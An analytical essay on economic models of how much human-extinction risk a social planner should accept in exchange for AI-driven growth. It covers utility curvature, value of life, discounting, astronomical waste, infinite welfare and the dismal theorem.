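People's own behaviour is much closer to 6. The 47,000 units roughly match an American's annual consumption in dollars, so the subsistence minimum in the calculations is probably one dollar a year. Consider someone with 40 years left to live who can pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life implies that this person would pay about $140. The paper's utility function implies far more than anyone pays. With a γ of 1.5 the person would pay $7,200, and with a γ of 2 they would pay $44,600 and live on the remaining $2,400 for the rest of the year.

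Growiec and Prettner do have a reason for measuring consumption in multiples of subsistence. It makes the results independent of whether one counts in dollars or euros, and it keeps flow utility positive for everyone who is alive. But this works only if the minimum is a realistic one, and nobody can live on a dollar a year. Raising it changes the thresholds a great deal:

| Yearly consumption at which utility is zero | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
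|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| $100 | 58% | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| $1,000 | 68% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

With a minimum of $1,000, the thresholds come much closer to Jones's. But no single minimum would match the evidence for every value of the curvature γ. For v to be 6, the minimum would have to be about $117 when γ is 1, $2,900 when γ is 1.5 and $6,700 when γ is 2. Jones avoids this problem because his constant ū lets him set the value of life separately from γ.

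Jones's 6 is therefore the better measure of what a year of life is worth to the person living it. It is less clear that it is the right figure for valuing the loss from human extinction. When people pay to reduce their own risk of dying, they expect their children, their friends and everyone else to live on. The amount they pay therefore reflects the value of their own remaining years and leaves out whatever they would pay for everyone else to survive.

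Jones's planner treats 10% of the population dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person faces the same 10% risk. At the end of his paper, Jones notes that many people feel the second is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower thresholds. *The Paradox of Doom*, also by Growiec and Prettner, gives one reason for the difference: people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but they can't make up for extinction this way. Their paper on p(doom) adds the argument that natural selection should have made people more averse to a risk everyone shares than to an equal risk that strikes people separately.

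A v of 6 includes no separate value for humanity's survival, as a variation on the 196-year result shows. With γ at 1.5 and everything else at the baseline, the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity in 63 years in return for 30% growth until then. The planner would also accept a 68% chance of extinction after 50 years, instead of 1.2%. Many people who would be content with 63 more years for themselves would still find the first trade appalling. The planner accepts it partly because the discount rate gives everything after year 63 only 15% of the total weight, and partly because the planner values those later years only as years of individual consumption and life.

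A planner who thinks extinction is worse than the loss of everyone's future welfare can directly count it as several times as bad. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls from 16% to 1.6%. A threshold of 0.28% requires a factor of about 57, and with γ at 2, a threshold of one in 87,000 requires a factor of 6,800. Someone might defend such factors, but they would have to argue from what is lost when humanity ends. The paper's utility function instead produces the same thresholds by making each person's own life worth hundreds or thousands of times what they consume.

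Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight people put on extinction would add to the discount rate, and they try several rates. This approach may be adequate for a danger that recurs every year. But it is wrong for a one-off gamble, because extra weight on extinction lowers the threshold directly, while a higher discount rate only makes the future count for less.

### The authors' own reservations

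Growiec and Prettner present their thresholds with some caution, because the same γ that describes saving and ordinary risk-taking also has to cover risks to humanity's existence. They call this uncharted territory, since patience about one's own spending may have little to do with prudence about extinction. They recommend Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general kind of utility function that separates attitudes to time from attitudes to risk. Using these preferences would not settle how much better life is than death, which accounts for most of the gap between their thresholds and Jones's.

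They also doubt that a planner's preferences would decide the matter, because a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the choice. They think such people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk, or may feel that competition forces them to gamble, and they treat the cases with a γ of 1 or less as a partial description of that situation. On this reading, the 45% threshold for logarithmic utility describes the risks such people might take on everyone's behalf more than the risks they should take. That reading is hard to reconcile with Chetty's evidence on ordinary workers, so the logarithmic case should count as a serious estimate of what people want. The authors also use this case to work out how much society should spend on safety, so those results don't depend on the extreme values of life.

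Their model does not let growth under AI vary over time or by chance, and it ignores how consumption is shared. Even an AI aligned with human welfare in general might weigh equality or population size differently from many of the people living under it, and the authors expect that some of those people could fare badly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticizes models of this kind more broadly, arguing that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of what makes a life good unspecified.

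The same difficulty affects the bad outcomes. Growiec and Prettner define doom as either extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but assign both zero welfare in their calculations. Disempowered people might still have lives worth living. If their lives were half as good as those in a successful future, and disempowerment were the only danger, the planner would accept twice the risk. If their lives were worse than death, the threshold would be lower than any figure above for the same γ and v.

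## How do discounting and the size of the future change the threshold?

In Jones's first model, where the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, neither the number of people nor the discount rate changes how much extinction risk the planner should accept. Both cancel because Jones assumes that survivors keep their higher consumption forever, so a larger or longer future increases the loss from extinction and the gain from AI in the same proportion.

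A longer future lowers the threshold only if the gain from AI does not grow with it. Suppose people on the safe path get one unit of welfare a year. If successful AI permanently raises this by 10%, the threshold p* is 9.1% whether the future lasts 1,000 years or a million.

Now suppose the 10% gain lasts only 50 years, after which the safe world catches up. AI adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 units in total, however long humanity survives. In a 1,000-year future p* is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. In a million-year future it is 0.0005%, or one in 200,000.

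Population growth has a similar effect. If there were ten times as many people after the first 50 years, the temporary gain would still go only to the small early population, but extinction would also prevent the later, larger population from existing. The threshold for the 1,000-year future would drop from 0.5% to 0.05%. With a permanent gain, it would stay at 9.1%.

AI might also make the future more populous, in which case the gain from AI does grow with the size of the future. Splitting Infinity's blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The planner then accepts a 52% risk of extinction. This result depends heavily on whether doubling the number of happy people doubles welfare. If welfare rises only with the logarithm of the population, the accepted risk falls to 36%, and with a more sharply curved function it falls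 to 8%.

### Low discount rates

Lowering the effective discount rate r from 2% to 0.1% increases the total weight on the future from the equivalent of about 50 undiscounted years to about 1,000. If AI's advantage is temporary, a lower rate should therefore lower the threshold, as it does in Jones's one-off model with bounded utility.

Take the most favourable case, in which successful AI delivers infinite consumption at once. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, Jones's formula for a singularity becomes

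p* = (1/7) × r/(r + 0.02)

The gain from AI is the total gap between the utility ceiling and the utility people would have had on the safe path, which comes to 1/(r + 0.02). As r approaches zero, total welfare under AI grows without limit, but this gain never exceeds 1/0.02 = 50 units. Since a year of life today is worth 6 units, immediate infinite wealth is worth about as much to a perfectly patient planner as eight more years of life per person at today's standard. That gain is large for anyone alive now but negligible compared with a future of a million years.

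The table applies this formula to several discount rates. The other two columns use Jones's model with 10% growth instead of infinite consumption.

| Effective discount rate r | Roughly equivalent future | p*, γ = 2, infinite consumption | p*, γ = 2, 10% growth | p*, γ = 1, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 7.1% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.68% | 0.54% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.07% | 0.06% | 80% |
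| One in a million | 1 million years | 0.0007% | 0.0006% | 80% |

Jones's own example is milder. He lowers r from 2% to 0.55%, which takes the threshold for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. He compares the effect to the argument of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that the size of the future should make people very reluctant to risk it. (The effect reverses if AI also cuts death rates.)

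With γ at 2, the low thresholds depend on the safe world eventually reaching the same ceiling. If AI also raised the ceiling by 10%, and the safe path never did, cutting the discount rate from 2% to 0.1% would lower p* for 10% growth only from 13.7% to 9.6%. The threshold would never fall below 9.1%, however patient the planner was. A very patient planner would therefore care mainly about whether AI would bring anything that a safe world could never achieve, and little about how fast AI makes people rich.

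### Patience when utility has no ceiling

With logarithmic utility, a more patient planner accepts a higher extinction risk, as the last column of the table shows. Each year of 10% growth adds five times as much utility as a year of 2% growth, so the gap between the AI path and the safe path keeps widening. In the distant future, flow utility under AI approaches five times its level on the safe path, so a planner who gives that future nearly all the weight will accept a risk of up to 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

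Growiec and Prettner find the same effect with 30% growth. As their discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the threshold under logarithmic utility rises from 45% to 88%. But the more patient planner is stricter about certain extinction on a fixed date, and would want it to be at least 267 years away instead of 42, because a fixed date rules out the endless rich future that a gamble might still allow.

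Growiec and Prettner conclude from these results that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because it cares more about the consumption that fast growth will eventually bring. But this does not hold for their preferred curvature. With γ at 1.5 and the same 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces their threshold from 0.28% to 0.08%. With γ at 2, the threshold falls from 0.00115% to 0.0002%.

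Their explanation covers only one of two opposing effects. A very impatient planner gains little from AI because even 30% growth takes some years to make people much richer, while a very patient one gains little because the economy would eventually get close to the same utility ceiling without AI. With γ at 1.5, the formulas give the highest threshold at a discount rate of about 3.6%. Below that rate, a more patient planner accepts less risk, so the claim about patient populations holds for unbounded utility but is mostly false when utility is bounded.

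### Is later welfare worth less?

The choice of discount rate, r, is partly a moral question. If the population is constant, r is the rate of pure time preference, ρ, plus any yearly risk that humanity ends for other reasons. Economists and philosophers have argued about ρ for a century.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who founded the theory of optimal saving in 1928, thought the discount rate on future wellbeing should be zero. Curing a headache today is no better than curing an equally bad one next year or in 300 years. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the preference for sooner benefits a bias towards the near. Over long periods, even modest rates greatly reduce the weight given to future lives. According to the Australian Treasury lecture on human extinction, at 5% a year one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. At 2% it counts for about 20,000,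 and at 0.1% for fewer than two.

The economist Tyler Cowen has a different argument for setting ρ to zero. Suppose a woman could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems better, since it is better for her and worse for no one, but a planner with a positive ρ may have to rank it lower because it comes later.

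A planner who always gives earlier welfare more weight must also accept that a death in 1900 was worse than an otherwise identical death today, which is hard to believe. The planner could instead discount only the future, but then their judgements would change as time passes. Discounting at 2%, they now give a year of life a century ahead about 14% of its full value. In a century they will give it full value, so they can already foresee regretting some of their earlier choices.

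Almost everyone accepts discounting later welfare for the chance that people won't be around to enjoy it. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason alone, which corresponds to a 90% chance of surviving the next century. If γ were 2, a planner who used Stern's rate and expected AI to leave this background risk unchanged would refuse AI that brought infinite consumption if its extinction risk were above 0.68%.

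The climate economist William Nordhaus was the best-known critic of Stern's rate. In his own climate model, ρ started at 3% and fell to about 1% over three centuries, values he chose to fit market interest rates and how much people actually save. When he replaced them with Stern's 0.1% and changed nothing else, the best carbon price for 2005 rose from $17 to $159 a ton.

Nordhaus also tested the low discount rate on a hypothetical case in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, by Stern's method, it would be worth giving up 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus thought this absurd. A planner who turns down infinite wealth because of a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction is reasoning in much the same way, since in both cases a tiny change to a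 very long future outweighs a huge change now.

Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern's discussion is unbalanced because it ignores agent-relative ethics, which permits people to care more about those close to them. They trace this view to David Hume and think it probably matches what most people believe. Parfit and Cowen answered an earlier version of the objection. They argued that someone may put their own children first without thinking that other children's welfare is worth less. Partiality is therefore a reason to limit what morality demands of people, but not a reason to value future welfare less. This seems a sound defence of a zero ρ. But it also means that a society could reasonably reject the planner's recommendation, because the planner in these models always maximizes total welfare.

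Kenneth Arrow worried about the sacrifice a zero ρ would require. He calculated that, on plausible assumptions, people would have to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants richer than themselves. Some economists reply that this only shows γ should be higher, so that benefits to richer descendants count for less. Either way, refusing AI is a smaller sacrifice, at least in models where AI affects only consumption, because people would keep what they have and the ordinary growth they expect, and would give up only the extra consumption AI would bring.

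A zero discount rate also brings back the problem of infinite welfare. If utility is bounded, any positive rate avoids this problem, even one far too small to affect ordinary decisions. But such a small rate would still affect the decision about AI. At a rate of one in a million, total welfare is finite, and the planner refuses almost any extinction risk.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

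Much of the confusion about discount rates comes from mixing up two kinds. Pure time preference applies to welfare. The rates that governments and investors use apply to money, or more exactly to consumption, and they are higher because people expect to be richer later and to get less out of an extra dollar. Ramsey's rule connects the two:

discount rate for money = ρ + γ × growth rate of consumption

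The Green Book, the British government's handbook for judging public spending, uses a discount rate of 3.5%, which includes an allowance for catastrophes. The government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks this down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth, with γ set to 1.

Only the first two parts, 1.5% in total, belong in the planner's calculation. The utility function already accounts for people getting richer, so adding the growth part would count it twice. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, this mistake would raise the threshold from 6.1% to 9.1%.

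According to the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the 1% for catastrophes covers such things as disruption from natural disasters, and includes a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when people are already doing well. Even this 1% is not a forecast of extinction. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would leave humanity only a 37% chance of lasting the century. For ρ alone, the guidance gives a plausible range of 0% to 1%. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended zero in its submission to the government's 2026 review.

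Experts agree more about the discount rate for money than about the rate for welfare. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts and found that more than three quarters would accept a 2% rate for money. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) found strong support for the same figure among philosophers. Jones's baseline discount rate is also 2%, but it applies to welfare, so these surveys do not support it.

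Experts' answers about ρ, the question that bears on the planner's choice, varied widely. The most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, according to a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). With a constant population and no other reason to discount, the median answer would cut Jones's threshold for 10% growth from 4.9% to 2.2% when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner's baseline of 3% is well above both the median and the mean. That baseline is also net of population growth, so if the population is growing, their ρ is even higher.

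Market interest rates alone cannot settle the choice of ρ and γ, although Nordhaus hoped they could. Suppose that capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. Ramsey's rule then requires ρ + 2% × γ to equal 5%. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) with a ρ of 3% fits these figures, and so does a γ of 2.45 with a ρ of 0.1%. For AI that brings 10% growth, with a constant population and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the threshold is 29% with the first pair and 0.27% with the second, so one planner would accept about a hundred times as much risk as the other. Choosing between them requires separate evidence about γ or a moral argument about ρ.

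### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for putting safety far ahead of speed comes from outside economics, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with an apparent case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Each second that humanity delays settling these stars therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

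Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speeding up technology, even with so much at stake each second. Galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time, while anything people do now could bring forward the settlement of space by years or decades at most. He estimates that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years.

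This is another temporary gain, but a far larger one. If deploying AI now brought a billion-year future a century sooner, and otherwise left it unchanged, p* would be 100 divided by a billion, or one in ten million. The number of people doesn't affect this result. If Bostrom had assumed a million times fewer people per star, the losses from a year's delay and from extinction would both be a million times smaller. The threshold falls as the future gets longer relative to the time AI would save.

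(The phrase has since changed its meaning. *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that writers now often use it for the loss if humanity never expands into space at all. Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

Bostrom's figure requires a discount rate very close to zero. He assumes that future welfare counts in full, though he suggests that his conclusion could survive some discounting. The exact trade-off could not survive much. If the future is equally good in every year once it begins, and the planner discounts at a constant rate, one percentage point of risk is worth the following delays:

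| Effective discount rate | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| One in a million | 10,000 years |
| One in a billion | 10 million years |

The effective discount rate includes any yearly risk of extinction that remains after AI arrives. So even someone with no time preference would reach Bostrom's figure only if humanity became almost perfectly safe from extinction. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, safety still outweighs small gains in speed, but a delay of several decades would be a serious loss.

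The length and size of the future are also uncertain. Critics of the argument point out that settling other stars may prove impossible, and that it may look feasible now only because nobody has seriously tried. Bostrom's larger numbers also rely on computers that exist only as designs. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, about 100 billion people have lived so far, and the future total could run into the trillions. The lecture also cites an estimate of a billion billion future people for each person who has ever lived, or about 10^29 in total. By comparison, if Earth held 10 billion people at a time and each lived for a century, there would be 10^14 lives over the next million years.

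Doubt about the long future helps the case for speed less than one might expect, because the planner averages over the possible lengths. For the 10% gain that lasts 50 years, p* is 0.5% if the future will certainly last 1,000 years. If there is a 1% chance that it will last a million years instead, p* falls to 0.05%. A sceptic who wants to keep the higher threshold has to be almost certain that the very long future won't happen, or else refuse to let small chances of enormous outcomes decide.

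The value of a long future also depends on whether the lives in it are worth living. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that they would be, since people commonly think present lives are, and a civilization able to settle the stars could presumably provide decent conditions. But animal lives may count too. The Australian Treasury lecture estimates that sentient vertebrates outnumber people by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one, and cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, the total welfare of life on Earth may already be negative. That suffering would also be a separate reason to want humanity to survive, since people might one day relieve some of it.

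Such doubts change the threshold substantially only if they are severe. If later years were on average a tenth as good as today's, the million-year threshold would rise from 0.0005% to 0.005%, which is still tiny. If the good and bad possibilities after the first 50 years cancelled exactly, giving that period an expected value of zero, only the first 50 years would count. The temporary 10% gain would last for all of those years, and p* would return to 9.1%.

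## What happens when future welfare is infinite?

Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, asked how careful humanity should be with technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, which could improve life but might also end it. An extremely cautious society would reject anything that lowered its chance of survival, however slightly, unless the gain was infinite. A very cautious one would accept a small enough risk for a large enough gain. Ng argued that the right attitude depends on whether humanity's expected welfare is infinite. If it is, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction carries an infinite expected loss, and no finite benefit can make up for it.

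Expected welfare can be infinite even if humanity is sure to die out one day. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and total welfare grows at a constant rate for as long as people survive. Then

expected welfare = welfare this year / (yearly extinction risk − growth rate of welfare)

provided the risk is larger than the growth rate. Otherwise the sum is infinite, because welfare grows at least as fast as the chance of being alive to enjoy it falls. Ng guessed that the risk was about 0.01% a year, which would give humanity a life expectancy of 10,000 years. World population alone was growing by more than 1% a year. If both rates continued forever, expected welfare would be infinite.

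Ng answered that the growth cannot continue. At 1% a year, the population after 20,000 years would be almost 3 × 10^86 times its present size. Even if people could travel at the speed of light, they could not reach enough matter to make up their bodies. Doubling the time would double the distance they could travel and give them eight times as much matter, but exponential growth eventually exceeds any increase of that kind.

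Welfare per person has a limit too, since a brain can feel only so much happiness. Genetic engineering might raise that limit a millionfold or even a trillionfold. Beyond some point, though, more happiness would need bigger brains, and matter would run short again. Ng concluded that expected welfare is enormous but finite, so humanity need only be very cautious. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" (2009) seemed to imply that people should give up all their current consumption to avoid a catastrophe. Ng still held his view decades later, and replied in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018) that such results do not apply when expected welfare is finite.

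### A paradox about favouring ourselves

An infinite future would also make it impossible for the present generation to favour itself consistently. Most people care about future generations, but less than they care about themselves. Suppose the present generation would give up one unit of its own welfare only if future people gained at least three. It would then count each future loss at a third of its size, but a small risk to an infinite future is an infinite expected loss, and a third of that is still infinite. The present generation would therefore have to act as if it were perfectly impartial on any question of survival.

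The present generation might instead accept a 0.1% risk to the future whenever its own welfare would rise by 100 units. Ng shows that this conflicts with the first exchange rate. Suppose the present generation demanded a million units for future people, instead of three, before it gave up one of its own, and in return demanded slightly more than 100 units before it accepted a risk to the future. Future people would lose a finite amount from the first change and gain an infinite amount of expected welfare from the second. The present generation could also gain if it made the first change large enough. Whatever the new rates were, both sides could then gain again in the same way, so no finite pair of exchange rates would be a stable compromise.

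### When the planner's sum is infinite

In the models of transformative AI with γ below 1, utility grows in the long run at (1 − γ) times the growth rate of consumption. Total welfare is infinite if the discount rate is no higher than that. Growiec and Prettner include a case with γ at 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%. On its safe path, utility grows 0.325 percentage points a year faster than the discount rate, so each century adds about 38% more to total welfare than the last one.

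Faster growth makes infinite welfare more likely. If γ is 0.7 and growth under AI is 30%, the sum of future welfare is infinite at any discount rate up to 9%. If γ is 0.83, which corresponds to an income elasticity of 1 for the value of life, the sum is infinite at rates up to 5.1%. Some of the evidence on what people pay for safety therefore implies infinite welfare under AI even at Growiec and Prettner's baseline discount rate of 3%. If γ is 1 or more, the sum is infinite only for a planner who does not discount at all.

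Where a sum is infinite, Growiec and Prettner's tables contain a label instead of a number ("TAI" is their abbreviation for transformative AI):

| Safe future | Future with AI | What the planner does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Finite | Refuses | "no TAI" |
| Finite | Infinite | Deploys at any risk short of certain extinction | "TAI" |
| Infinite | Infinite | Has no answer | "not defined" |

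The "no TAI" label appears where AI would bring certain extinction on a fixed date. In this case, a small change in the discount rate can reverse the planner's choice. At a rate of 1%, the planner would accept extinction after 36 years in exchange for 30% growth until then. At 0.6%, the same formulas give 56 years. At 0.5%, welfare in the safe future becomes infinite, and the planner would refuse AI even if extinction were a billion years away.

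In the "TAI" cases, the highest acceptable one-off risk rises more gradually. At a discount rate of 3%, it is 40% for 5% growth, 88% for 9% growth and 100% for 10% growth, when welfare in the AI future becomes infinite. Jones's model also gives 100% for infinite consumption when γ is 1 or less. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. But the unappealing result could equally be a reason to doubt that the planner should maximize expected welfare. It is not evidence about how quickly people tire of extra consumption.

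Ng considered a similar case, in which welfare could become infinite only if people transformed themselves, for example by genetic engineering. He thought humanity should then be extremely cautious about everything except self-transformation, and still very cautious about that. The planner in the AI models has less reason to be cautious, because refusing AI means permanently giving up the infinite future.

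When both futures are infinite, the planner cannot even prefer a 1% risk of extinction to a 99% risk.

### A mislabelled case

Growiec and Prettner write "no TAI" in one table where the comparison is actually undefined. The table covers AI whose yearly extinction risk rises with consumption up to a cap. With γ at 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, the entry is "no TAI" at every growth rate. They explain in a note that welfare in the safe future is infinite, so the planner refuses TAI however low the cap is.

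That would follow only if the AI future were finite. A constant yearly risk has the same effect as extra discounting, so once the risk is close to its cap, the AI future is infinite as long as

r + cap ≤ (1 − γ) × growth under AI

For 5% growth, the right-hand side is 1.5%, so welfare is infinite in both futures for any cap up to 1.3% a year. For 30% growth, the same is true for any cap up to 8.8%. The label should be "not defined" up to those caps and "no TAI" only above them. The printed result is implausible given the next column of the same table, where the discount rate is 1% and the planner accepts a cap of up to 1.02% for 5% growth and 8.5% for 30% growth. If the note were right, lowering the discount rate to 0.2% would make the same planner refuse even a cap of one in a billion.

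The paper's other uses of "no TAI" for infinite safe futures are correct, because total welfare in the AI future is finite in both scenarios. In one, extinction comes on a fixed date, so the sum stops there. In the other, the yearly risk rises by the same amount each year without a cap, so the chance of survival eventually shrinks faster than utility can grow at any exponential rate.

The planner in these models compares average welfare over all of humanity's possible lifespans, which is infinite even for AI with a capped risk. A planner who compared actual outcomes would have a different reason to refuse such AI, whatever the cap. If some yearly risk remains forever, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so its actual welfare will be finite. On the safe path, which has no extinction risk in this model, actual welfare is infinite.

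### Comparing running totals

Economists have been looking for ways to rank infinite futures since the 1960s, mostly because they wanted to treat all generations equally. One way is to compare running totals of welfare. Under the catching-up criterion, as defined in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025), one future is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. Under the closely related overtaking criterion, it is better if, from some date onwards, its running total is always higher.

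The planner can apply these criteria to the expected welfare of each year. Suppose γ is 0.7, the discount rate is 0.2%, and AI brings 5% growth but carries a 99% risk of immediate extinction. For almost 600 years, the safe path has the higher total expected welfare. After that, deploying AI has the higher total permanently, because utility grows so much faster with AI that it outweighs the small chance of survival. The planner would therefore deploy at any risk short of certain extinction.

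With bounded utility, no discounting and an endless future, the planner does the reverse and refuses any extinction risk, however small. In Jones's model with γ at 2, growing at 10% instead of 2% brings each person a total gain of 40 units of utility, however long the future lasts. A 1% risk of extinction lowers expected utility by 0.07 units a year in the long run, which is 1% of the ceiling of 7. The accumulated loss exceeds the gain after about 570 years and keeps growing. With a risk of one in a million, this takes 5.7 million years.

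With Jones's growth rates and no discounting, running totals give these thresholds:

| Assumption | p* |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | 100% |
| γ = 1 | 80% |
| γ = 2 | 0 |
| γ = 2, and only AI can ever raise the ceiling, by 10% | 9.1% |

As the discount rate falls towards zero, the ordinary thresholds for the last three rows approach the same values, so comparing running totals is consistent with the earlier results and extends them. The comparison also settles the mislabelled case, where the planner accepts a cap of up to 0.975% a year for 5% growth and about 8.5% for 30% growth. Both figures are close to those in the paper's next column.

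A well-known drawback of running totals is that they depend on the order of counting. A future in which welfare alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever and one in which it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 both contain infinitely many good and bad years. Yet the first is better by the catching-up criterion, because its total is never behind and is repeatedly ahead. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) discusses how both criteria conflict with the principle that rearranging who gets what should make no difference. An infinite population can be listed in many ways, and people arguably have no natural order as years do.

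This matters little for a one-off gamble on AI. In each example above, one option has higher expected welfare in every year from some year on, and its lead grows without limit. The planner would reach the same answer counting the years in any order.

A more serious drawback is that the criteria violate continuity, the principle that a very small change in welfare should not reverse a ranking. With γ at 2 and no discounting, the planner prefers AI with no extinction risk to the safe path but refuses AI with a one-in-a-trillion risk, even though expected welfare under the two kinds of AI differs by a minute amount in every year. The criteria also leave some futures unranked, such as two whose welfare totals keep overtaking each other.

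Some such drawback is unavoidable. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous and complete ranking of infinite futures can both treat any two generations alike and count as an improvement every change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Nakamura gives up part of the last requirement and ranks futures by their long-run average welfare. With γ at 2, people on the safe path and people with AI both approach the ceiling of 7, so both futures have a long-run average of 7. A 1% extinction risk lowers AI's expected average to 6.93, so this planner too refuses any risk. But the ranking also gives no credit to perfectly safe AI, even if it makes everyone richer for a thousand years, because the long-run average stays the same.

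### Comparing probabilities

Another approach is to compare options only by how likely they are to lead to an infinite future. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) takes this idea from the philosopher George Schlesinger, who wrote about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Schlesinger proposed that if every option has infinite expected value, people should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward.

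Schlesinger's rule treats all infinite futures as equally good, so the planner picks the path more likely to lead to one. The safe path is certain to, whereas AI with a one-off risk of p has only a 1 − p chance. The planner therefore refuses any risk, whatever γ is. Running totals can rank one infinite future above another, and they give the opposite answer when γ is 0.7, allowing a risk of 99%. But under Schlesinger's rule, the planner would choose a certain but barely tolerable eternity over a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful one, which seems at least as hard to accept as the 99% gamble.

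Bostrom considers a more general version of the rule, which first maximizes the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and uses finite welfare only to break ties. He explains that this is disturbing because an act that raised the probability of an infinite good by 0.00000000000001% would be right even if it was certain to destroy a million species like ours. Enormous finite stakes raise a milder form of the same problem. Ng had already rejected absolute priorities in the trade-off between present and future welfare, arguing that anyone who cares about two things at all will give up a tiny enough amount of one for a large enough amount of the other.

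Schlesinger's rule also does not help if humanity is certain to die out eventually on both paths, because neither path then has any chance of an infinite outcome. The expected welfare of both can still be infinite, as in Ng's formula.

### Physical limits and background risk

The planner could also avoid these problems by showing that the sums are finite. Ng's limits on matter and brains make them finite for any planner who discounts at a constant rate, however low. His argument about matter would hold even in an infinite universe, because it depends only on how far people can travel in a given time.

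If consumption could never exceed a million times today's level, the safe economy would reach this limit in about 790 years and an AI economy growing at 30% would reach it in 46. With γ at 0.7 and Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, total future welfare then becomes finite in both economies at a discount rate of 0.2%, and p* is 65%. It falls to 11% at a discount rate of 0.02% and to about 1% at 0.002%, so a physical limit has the same effect as bounded utility.

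The planner can assume that future welfare is finite without giving up any ethical principle, but has to be completely sure of it. Bostrom imagines that our descendants might discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people. If the planner thinks there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this, expected welfare is infinite again.

Bostrom also thinks the universe is probably infinite already and contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people on other planets. If so, human extinction would not change the total amount of welfare in the universe, and neither would anything else people do. He calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. The economic models of AI avoid it only because their planner counts humanity's welfare alone.

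The remaining option is to include the risk of extinction from other causes, which adds to the discount rate. If utility is bounded, even a tiny constant risk of this kind makes both sums finite, though p* is then tiny too.

With γ at 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare in the safe future is infinite unless the background risk of extinction exceeds 0.325% a year, which would give humanity a life expectancy of only about 300 years. With 30% growth, welfare in the AI future stays infinite up to a background risk of 8.8% a year. Between those two figures, only the AI future has infinite welfare, so the planner accepts any risk from AI short of certain extinction. Below 0.325%, welfare is infinite in both futures and the planner cannot rank them.

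For expected welfare to stay finite, the background risk must also not fall too quickly. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and falls steadily, halving every century, as people learn to protect themselves. Humanity then has an 87% chance of never dying out, and for a planner who does not discount, the expected welfare of the safe future is infinite again.

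## Should a tiny probability of an enormous loss decide the matter?

Even if future welfare is finite, it can be so large that a tiny chance of losing it outweighs everything else. Economists have debated such cases mainly when discussing climate change, and philosophers when discussing gambles over lives.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the worst outcomes can dominate an economic calculation no matter how unlikely they are. His "dismal theorem" assumes that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

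Suppose γ is 2 and utility is −1/c, so it is −1 at today's consumption. There is a 1% chance that consumption will halve, a 0.5% chance that it will fall to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it will fall to an eighth, and so on. Utility in these cases is −2, −4, −8 and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but twice as bad, so each adds −0.02 to expected utility, and the total is minus infinity. If each outcome were only a quarter as likely as the one before, together they would add only −0.04.

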